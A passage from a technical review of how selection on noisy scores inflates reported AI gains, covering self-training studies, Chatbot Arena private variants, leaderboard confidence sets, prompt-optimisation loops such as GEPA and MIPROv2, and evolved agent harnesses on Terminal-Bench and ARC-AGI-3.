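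Xu, Yan and colleagues then dropped the threshold. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and compared it with the trained model's 128 attempts using Fisher's exact test. If training has changed nothing, each correct answer is equally likely to fall on any of the 1,536 attempts, and the trained model made one twelfth of them. When a problem has only one correct answer, the probability that it came from the trained model is therefore about 8%. When a problem has two, the probability that both came from the trained model is 0.7%. A correction for testing 60 problems limits the expected share of detections that are false to 5%.

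They checked the new test by treating each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model. It detected no improvement in any of the eleven. The results for trained models were:

| Training method | Seed | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved problems, of 60 | Improved among 22 rarely solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, chosen by majority vote | 0 | +3.3 | 19 | 2 |
| | 1 | −1.5 | 4 | 1 |
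| | 2 | +0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Own answers, checked against the key | 0 | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Answers from a stronger teacher | 0 | +13.0 | 36 | 10 |
| | 1 | +14.7 | 37 | 11 |
| | 2 | +15.8 | 33 | 8 |

The last method, distillation, trains the model on answers from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model. It used about as much training data as the self-training methods, and its gain held up under the stricter test on all three seeds. It improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The evidence for entirely new abilities is weaker. Of the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, distillation improved results on five in at least one run and self-training did so on two, but the difference is not significant.

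The majority-vote rows also show how reporting only the best run inflates the gain. The best seed gained 3.3 points, while the average gain was 0.8. On another set of 175 problems, the three seeds changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, an average of about zero, but a paper with only the first run would have reported a 4-point gain.

Comparing results with a measured null can confirm an apparent harm as well as dismiss one. On a set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, models trained with the two self-training methods failed 106 and 88 problems that the original model could solve. The untrained model typically lost 8 under the same procedure, so most of these losses were real. A safety result was less robust. Self-training seemed to reduce refusals by 10 percentage points on a set of ten harmful requests, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. Repeated tests could rule out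 only a change larger than about 11 points. All of these results come from one model family and three short rounds of training.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies also choose among finished models, sometimes using the same public leaderboard where they later advertise the winner. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests.

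In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 variants to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

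To estimate the advantage, the researchers simulated a company that submits several variants with an average score of 1,200 and publishes the best. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures imply very different spreads between variants, with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

In a real test, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B submitted under different names scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

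LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that the gap between the two Aya-Vision-8B scores was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It argued that any company could submit variants under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model was part of the site's purpose.

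The two estimates differ because the simulation includes real differences between variants, while LMArena's estimate covers only noise. With 3,000 votes between closely matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and less if many votes are ties. The best of 50 equally good models would then score up to 14 points above its true level by chance, so LMArena's 11 points is a reasonable estimate of the inflation from noise. The simulation's larger gains require large differences between the variants. If those differences are real, most of the published model's higher score reflects better performance, although a competitor that tested only one variant had no chance to find a better one.

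LMArena is right that the gap between the two identical models was ordinary noise, but noise alone is enough to inflate a score when a company picks the highest of several. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that precision, the highest score would be about 22 points above the average.

New votes reduce this inflation at a rate that depends on whether the old ones still count. If Arena combines them, the share of the inflation that remains is

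private votes / (private votes + new votes)

With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the initial error remains, so an 11-point error falls to 6.6 points. Discarding the private votes would remove this error immediately. New votes don't correct the biases of Arena's voters, who may prefer longer or more flattering answers than a company's customers do.

LMArena promised in its reply to mark the score of a company's model as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, applies to any model tested privately before release, but specifies only "enough fresh votes" and not whether the private votes still count. Companies may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit,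 such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Without those disclosures, readers can't tell how many candidates the published model beat.

### Which models could really be the best

A leaderboard is a search even if every company submits only one model, because readers look for the highest score among all the entries.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. Two entries shared first place at 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. That is small compared with the errors on 30-question tests, but 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time and the third-placed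 entry 26%. They placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the data.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) reports even less certainty about other leaderboards. In simulations calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. Ordinary confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, because each one covers a single model's score and doesn't account for choosing the highest score.

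The paper proposes a confidence set of models that could plausibly be the best. A program resamples the questions many times, keeping all the models' results on each question together, to estimate how much of each model's gap from the best could be due to chance. After adjusting for the number of models compared, it keeps every model it can't rule out as the best. The 95% sets contained the true best model at least 95% of the time and held between 8 and 35 models. The top rankings were also unstable in a simulated version of Chatbot Arena.

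Both methods need only the results for each question, so leaderboard operators could publish such groups alongside the rankings. But the calculations include only the listed models. If a company tried 27 variants on the benchmark and submitted one, the search also included the other 26, and the winner's score may be inflated by more than either method estimates.

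## Prompt optimisers and self-improvement loops

A company that tests 27 model variants has to train each one first. Searching over prompts costs far less, and software can run the whole search unattended. In a keep-if-better loop, a language model rewrites its own instruction over many rounds, called generations:

1. Run the current instruction on some examples and collect a few failures.
2. Show the failures to the model and ask it for several improved instructions.
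3. Score each rewrite on a small selection set of questions.
4. If the best rewrite scores higher than the current instruction, adopt it. Otherwise keep the current one.

Most systems use the same selection set in every generation. They replace the current instruction, or incumbent, only with a rewrite that scores higher on those questions, so the selection score in a run's log can only rise, even if no rewrite helps on any other question.

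The first section's formulas give a rough estimate of false progress. Suppose a loop tries four rewrites in each of 20 generations, all 80 are equally good, and any two score differently on 20% of questions. With 16 selection questions, the noise specific to each rewrite is √(0.1/16), or 7.9 percentage points, and the top-scoring rewrite would score about 19 points above its true accuracy. With 256 questions, the excess would be about 5 points.

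### How GEPA and MIPROv2 search

Two well-known prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, are available in DSPy, a programming framework for applications built on language models. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search that keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single incumbent:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool at random, from among those with the best score on at least one validation question. Prompts that lead on more questions are likelier picks.
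2. Run it on a few training examples, three by default.
3. Show a second model the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same few examples, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

MIPROv2 separates writing prompts from choosing among them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version. A model first writes a fixed set of instructions, and the program collects worked examples. The program then uses a statistical model to predict which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, tests them on small batches of questions and updates the predictions. Periodically, it scores the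 most promising combination on the full set. It returns the combination with the best full-set score.

Validation sets can be very small. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends 30 to 300 examples in total, with half of them for validation if there are fewer than 200. A developer with 30 examples would choose prompts using 15 of them. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, GEPA uses the training examples for validation if the developer supplies no separate set.

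GEPA chooses its prompt by validation score, but Agrawal and colleagues measured its published gains on separate test questions, so this choice does not inflate them. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average test score over six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. With a similar number of program runs, the optimisers MIPROv2 and TextGrad reached 58.7% and 59.1%.

### Hu and Tang's pre-registered experiment

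Hu and Tang ran keep-if-better loops for 20 generations, with four rewrites per generation, and compared the selection scores with accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which both rewrote the prompts and answered the questions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they seek), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request) and GSM8K. Each loop started from a prompt of one short sentence, such as "Classify the question."

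The researchers fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan shortly before the first of 336 runs. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs had finished, and disclosed this along with other deviations. In earlier trial runs, the failures shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied feedback. The main study took the failures from a separate pool of 256 questions, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

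The table gives averages over eight runs for loops that use greedy acceptance, meaning they accept the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current version. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Selection questions | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| | 64 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| | 256 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
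| | 64 | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| | 256 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 13.2 |
| | 64 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| | 256 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 19.6 |
| | 64 | −1.1 | 12.2 |
| | 256 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the 16-question loops appeared to gain 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell slightly.

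Some of each gap comes from the starting instruction rather than the search, because that instruction can also score well by chance on a set of 16 questions. When Hu and Tang repeated the 7B TREC runs on the same eight selection sets with a much stricter acceptance rule, the instruction changed in only one run, but the average gap was still 8.6 points. Relative to the starting instruction's own gap, inflation over the last ten generations averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

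A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the held-out gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. The larger set made no clear difference on GSM8K or Banking77. The extra accuracy on TREC required sixteen times as many scored answers.

The gains on TREC were real and large. An instruction that Hu and Tang wrote by hand, defining all 50 question types, raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by less than one point, compared with 14 to 24 points for the loops. The loops' best instructions described the broad categories, gave worked examples and restricted the output format.

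### Most later rewrites do harm

In some runs with 256 selection questions, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions, including rewrites that the loop rejected. Qwen3.5-4B is a newer model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model and task | First rewrites that helped | Average effect | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 100% | +6.8 | 8% | −13.5 |
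| 1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | −11.5 | 4% | −10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | −7.7 | 39% | −2.3 |
| 7B, TREC | 100% | +4.9 | 15% | −7.2 |
| 7B, Banking77 | 25% | −0.3 | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 100% | +25.9 | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 100% | +14.0 | 20% | −1.0 |

The figures for first rewrites are rough, because each comes from one or two runs of about four rewrites each. The pattern for later rewrites is clearer, as most of them lowered accuracy in every row, and a few lowered it drastically. This was still true when a stronger 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, and only 9 to 20% of its later rewrites helped.

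Harmful rewrites make the winner's curse worse, because the loop adopts only those that appear to help. Suppose that every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and that the measured change has a noise of 5 points. Each rewrite then has a 16% chance of appearing to help. Those that do appear to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average but actually lower it by 5, an overstatement of 7.6 points. With four rewrites per generation and independent errors, the loop would adopt one in about half of all generations. If it scored each generation on fresh questions, accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points per generation on average, even though every adopted rewrite appeared to help.

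The noise model from the first section predicts the average overstatement well at a loop's first decision. Hu and Tang estimated the typical quality of rewrites from a separate pilot and the noise from the loop's own per-question results. The table compares the model's predictions with the results for rewrites that greedy loops adopted in the first generation, averaged over the four settings.

| Selection questions | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
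|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The match with 16 questions is close overall, but the errors in individual settings are larger. The model predicted 5.9 points for the 1.5B model on TREC, where the observed value was 1.9. On Banking77, it predicted 7.0, and the observed value was 12.9. Each observed value is an average of only four to six adopted rewrites.

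### Reusing the selection set and lock-in

After the first generation, the incumbent's score also comes from a search on the same questions, which affects every later comparison. The error in a rewrite's measured gain is the rewrite's error minus the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 72% on the selection set. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% and average luck will score 65%, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would block harmful rewrites as well as good ones, because any replacement would have to beat a score inflated by luck.

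Lock-in is weaker if rewrites keep some of the incumbent's lucky points. A rewrite that resembles the incumbent will get many of the same questions right. If it keeps 10 of the 12 lucky points, it will score 75% and replace the incumbent.

Some of the evidence fits lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in the model, which assumes fresh questions. Apparent improvements also became rare. In the runs that scored every rewrite on held-out questions, the share of rewrites with a positive measured effect fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten.

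It is less clear that lock-in made the loops miss real improvements. In those last ten generations, 16% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the held-out questions, but only 2.3% did so by more than 1.8 points, about one standard error. The small apparent improvements could be noise in the held-out scores.

Drawing a new selection set every generation would prevent lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 questions, loops with fresh sets adopted twice as many rewrites as loops that reused one set, and 39% of the adopted rewrites were harmful, compared with 25% for the loops that reused one set. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with a reused set. With only three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an incumbent prompt with a score inflated by luck can keep a loop from adopting some harmful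 rewrites.

### Stricter acceptance rules

If most rewrites do harm, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting one. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The program runs the current version and the rewrite on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the rewrite at each remaining question. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The program adopts the rewrite if the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

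If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds even though the program checks the wealth after every question and may stop early. It covers one rewrite at a time, so a run that tests 80 useless rewrites could still adopt up to four on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if the program first picks the best of several rewrites on the same questions, or reuses the questions in later generations.

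Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 questions to select rewrites and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 rewrites per run, and the check found no improvement in 72 to 100% of them. PACE adopted fewer than one per run. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points under greedy acceptance and did not change under PACE. A rule that rejected every rewrite would have done equally well in this experiment.

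In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful sentence in the starting instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE removed the sentence and made no other changes, while 30 to 42% of the changes under greedy acceptance were useless or harmful. With a milder harmful sentence, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. PACE is therefore good at avoiding useless changes but can miss moderate gains.

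Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three other rules in their pre-registered runs:

- McNemar's test adopts the best rewrite only if its lead over the incumbent is statistically significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The pilot-calibrated rule uses a pilot run to learn how good rewrites usually are, then adopts a rewrite only if its expected true effect is positive.

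If the errors are independent, the pilot-calibrated rule amounts to a minimum lead. With an average true effect of μ, a spread of s between rewrites and a noise of e, that lead is

minimum lead = −μ × e²/s²

For later rewrites by the 1.5B model on TREC, the pilot gave μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 points. If 16 questions give 10 points of noise, a rewrite needs a lead of about 19 points. With 256 questions, the noise would fall to 2.5 points, and a lead of just over 1 point would be enough.

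The table shows the held-out gains after whole runs with 16 selection questions.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Averaged over all four settings, the pilot-calibrated rule scored 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. McNemar's test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, which prevented losses on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

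Hu and Tang tested PACE in its published form only on single decisions. With 16 questions, PACE almost never adopts a change, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. For exploratory whole runs, they used a related betting test that adjusts its bet sizes. On TREC, this test gained less than greedy acceptance in every comparison. On Banking77, it never changed the instruction and so avoided the losses seen in greedy loops with the 1.5B model.

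The stricter rules helped with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while PACE raised it by 0.02 and the pilot-calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because lock-in already protected the greedy loops from some bad rewrites. A strict rule can also miss one of the few rewrites that bring a large gain, and missing that gain outweighs avoiding many small drops in accuracy.

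Other researchers have tried to control errors over a whole run. *SGM* (2025) confirms each proposed change on fresh questions and counts both failed and successful attempts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also limits false acceptances across rounds, and its method reached higher final scores than SGM and PACE. This result does not conflict with Hu and Tang's finding that strict rules did no better than greedy acceptance, because SGM and PACE also use strict rules.

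### Validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran both optimisers with 600 held-out questions. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and MIPROv2 tested only instructions, in 24 trials. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Optimiser and task | Validation questions | Gain in validation score | Held-out gain |
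|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, twice the real gain. On Banking77, it implied a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. GEPA uses these scores internally to choose a prompt, so they do not cast doubt on the test results that Agrawal and colleagues published.

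The small validation set did not make GEPA's prompts measurably worse. One reason is that GEPA uses most of its budget on validation, so a smaller set leaves more for new prompts. Within 1,000 scored answers, GEPA called the larger model for a new prompt about 40 times with 16 validation questions, but three to five times with 256. The comparison therefore matches the number of scored answers but not the larger model's work.

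Searching longer did not remove the inflation. In new runs with 2,250 scored answers, GEPA's pool held an average of 91 prompts with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256. On TREC, the validation gain with 16 questions was 45.0 points, compared with a real gain of 18.5. With 256 questions, the gains were 17.0 and 19.0 points, respectively.

On TREC, the larger set roughly doubled MIPROv2's real gain. The proposed instructions were almost identical for both set sizes, so the improvement came from choosing better among them. With 16 questions, several instructions often tied for first place, and in three of the ten runs MIPROv2 returned the instruction it had started from.

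Most of these searches began with a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. Developers often start with a prompt that already works, so Hu and Tang also restarted both kinds of search from good prompts found in earlier runs. The loop results are averaged over eight runs and the GEPA results over five.

| Search and task | Selection questions | Gain in selection score | Held-out gain |
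|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 questions, nearly all of the apparent gain was inflation. The researchers added four of the eight loop runs after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The inflation was large in both the original and the added runs.

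Other recent work also found that validation scores overstated gains, though by varying amounts. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a sentiment-classification prompt that raised validation accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% but test accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.3%. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, about two thirds as much. The validation questions also supplied the feedback for rewriting the prompts, so the lost third may reflect overfitting to those questions as well as luck in selecting the prompts.

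### A 64-question audit

An audit, which rescores instructions on a small held-out set after the search, can measure the real gain. Hu and Tang estimated how accurate audits are by scoring the starting instruction and the incumbent on part of their held-out set, then comparing the measured gain with the gain on 300 other held-out questions. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection questions. Typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error.

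| Estimate of the gain | Extra scored answers | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 32 questions | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Auditing with 64 questions removes the average bias and needs only a tenth more answers than the search alone. But a single audit is off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average real gain in these runs (6.2 points). An audit of this size can detect a false gain of 20 points, but it cannot show whether a gain of 3 points is real. Shrinkage, which needs no extra answers, removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

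The number of audit questions needed for a given precision depends on v, the variance of the difference between the two instructions on one question. With m audit questions, the standard error of the measured gain is √(v/m). Hu and Tang's results imply a v of about 0.17, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for 64 questions. The typical error in the table is slightly larger because the 300 comparison questions are noisy too. A standard error of 2 points would require about 420 questions.

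### Limits of the evidence

Hu and Tang's experiments cover short instructions for classification and school mathematics. The models that answered questions had at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest model that wrote prompts had 27 billion. Hu and Tang did not test code, agents or the strongest current models. If an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, the variation adds measurement noise, which their statistical model predicts will increase the winner's curse.

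All of their tasks have answer keys, so the inflation they measured comes almost entirely from noise. When a language model judges the answers, its bias can inflate the gain as well. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the search chose a prompt on 24 tasks under a noisy judge, and the researchers then scored it on 500 tasks about other topics. On those 500 tasks, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The researchers used the same scoring method for both sets, so the larger test removes the inflation from selecting on noisy scores, but not the inflation from the judge's bias.

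## Evolved agent harnesses and programs against repeated sampling

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions. The software around the model, called its harness, consists of prompts, tools, a memory and control code that determines when to retry or stop. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model perceives and acts on its surroundings.

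Harness evolution extends the prompt searches of the previous section to the whole harness. After each round of tasks, a second agent reads the transcripts and any scores, then rewrites the prompts, tools or code. When the budget runs out, the search usually returns the best-scoring harness.

*HERO* (2026) describes a method called Meta-Harness, in which a second agent can read the source code, transcripts and scores of earlier candidate harnesses. In *HERO*'s own runs, this agent wrote three candidates per round, and the search kept the original harness if none scored higher.

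### Why fresh tasks are not enough

Held-out rescoring can confirm that an evolved harness is better, but only a compute-matched baseline can show whether the search was a good use of compute. Suppose an agent solves 70% of new tasks with its old harness and 74% with an evolved one, so the gain is real. If the search used as much compute as five attempts per task, the developer could instead have made five attempts at each task with the old harness and picked one. If that solves 76%, repeated sampling would have been a better use of the same compute.

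### Five attempts on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that earlier work on harness evolution lacked both checks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as recovering a damaged database. Unit tests decide whether it succeeded. Every method started from a harness with a single tool, for running commands, and had five attempts per task:

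- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and returns one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row and shows the agent a summary of the previous one each time.
- Harness evolution tries all the tasks once with each of five successive harnesses, using the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, known as AHE.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness after each attempt at a task, for that task only.

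The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
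| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

In the first column, test results were used only for grading. Parallel sampling had the model pick the best of its own five attempts, and harness evolution used the last harness it produced. Parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points. The rise from 67.6% with one attempt to 82.0% with five suggests that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes on roughly 15% of tasks. If so, the standard error of the 4.9-point lead is about 1.7 points. The lead is therefore probably real, but harness evolution scored only 0.8 points below a single attempt, a difference that could easily be chance.

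The second column is harder to interpret because parallel sampling returned any attempt that passed the tests, and that attempt was then graded on the same tests. Its 82.0% is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five tries, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. Harness evolution used the tests to guide the rewriting and select the best harness, but not to choose among answers. Comparing 82.0% with 69.7% therefore means comparing the best of five attempts with a single attempt.

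Pass@5 is a fairer comparison because it gives both methods the answer key. On this measure, parallel sampling leads by 3.0 points on average, and all of that lead comes from the smallest model. Harness evolution was 9.5 points behind with GPT-5.4 mini and 1.6 behind with Opus 4.6, but 2.2 ahead with GPT-5.4. On single attempts, harness evolution scored 2.1 points higher than the original harness. These results don't show that harness evolution is much worse than sampling, but they give little reason to prefer it. The first column is the relevant one for developers whose tasks come without tests, because they can't get the 82.0%.

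With Opus 4.6, harness evolution still trailed parallel sampling after the budget doubled to ten attempts. Without tests, it scored 71.9%, compared with 73.6% for parallel sampling. With tests, it solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling. Harness scaling did best with tests, at 94.4%, slightly ahead of sequential refinement at 93.1%.

The second agent's edits to the harnesses looked sensible, and included rules about producing results early, reminders when time was running out and checks for missing files. Under harness scaling, many edits recorded the solution to a single task, such as the correct way to count the tokens in one dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly memorised fixes that a competent agent could rediscover within an attempt, while a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved. The sampling results also suggest such a core.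 If every task had a 67.6% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would solve 99.6% of them, but they solved only 82.0%.

AHE's developers could object that the experiment used only part of their method. Wang and colleagues switched off a component that searches outside sources for harnesses suited to the benchmark, to measure what the agent learns from feedback. They also tested only AHE, although their criticism covers Meta-Harness and AEVO too. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), the AEVO paper, reports gains over both fixed and agent-based search procedures, but gains over other elaborate searches don't show whether repeated sampling would have done as well.

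### Unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving harnesses, 10 for choosing among them and 34 for the final test. On the 34 unseen tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

This removes the advantage of tuning on the test tasks, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain. With the same 15% disagreement, the standard error of the average change is about 2.7 points, so the result would be compatible with a true improvement of up to about 5 points.

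*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on unseen tasks. Nine models each used feedback from 160 tasks to evolve a harness for an agent run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The final scores came from 448 other tasks. Every evolved harness beat the starting one, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. The best scored 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a combination of harnesses that people had built for the separate task types.

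About 13 of the 16.6 points came from web-search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The starting harness had only a command tool and a way to submit an answer, and the winning model, GPT-5.6 Sol, added tools for searching and reading web pages. The resulting harness gained only 3.2 points on office tasks. A new harness can therefore help a lot when the old one lacks something the tasks require. Terminal-Bench tasks mostly need a command line, which Wang and colleagues' starting harness already had.

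The *Evo-Bench* figures probably overstate the gain on ordinary tasks. *Evo-Bench* ran candidate tasks with 12 harnesses, removed those where better harnesses did not raise scores, and favoured those where they raised scores most. This makes sense for comparing models as harness engineers, but it selects tasks where a new harness is likely to help. The main results also come from single runs and include no repeated-sampling baseline.

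### Adapting a harness to one game

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench left too little room for a better harness, so they turned to games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The score for each completed level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

with a cap of 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore earns only a quarter of a point for the level. Later levels count for more in the game's score.

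The comparison used 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game. It started from VISTA, a harness designed for visual games, with its memory switched off. The other versions let the agent update its memory during the game, and some also let it write its own tools and instructions.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
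| VISTA with memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with memory, tools and instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

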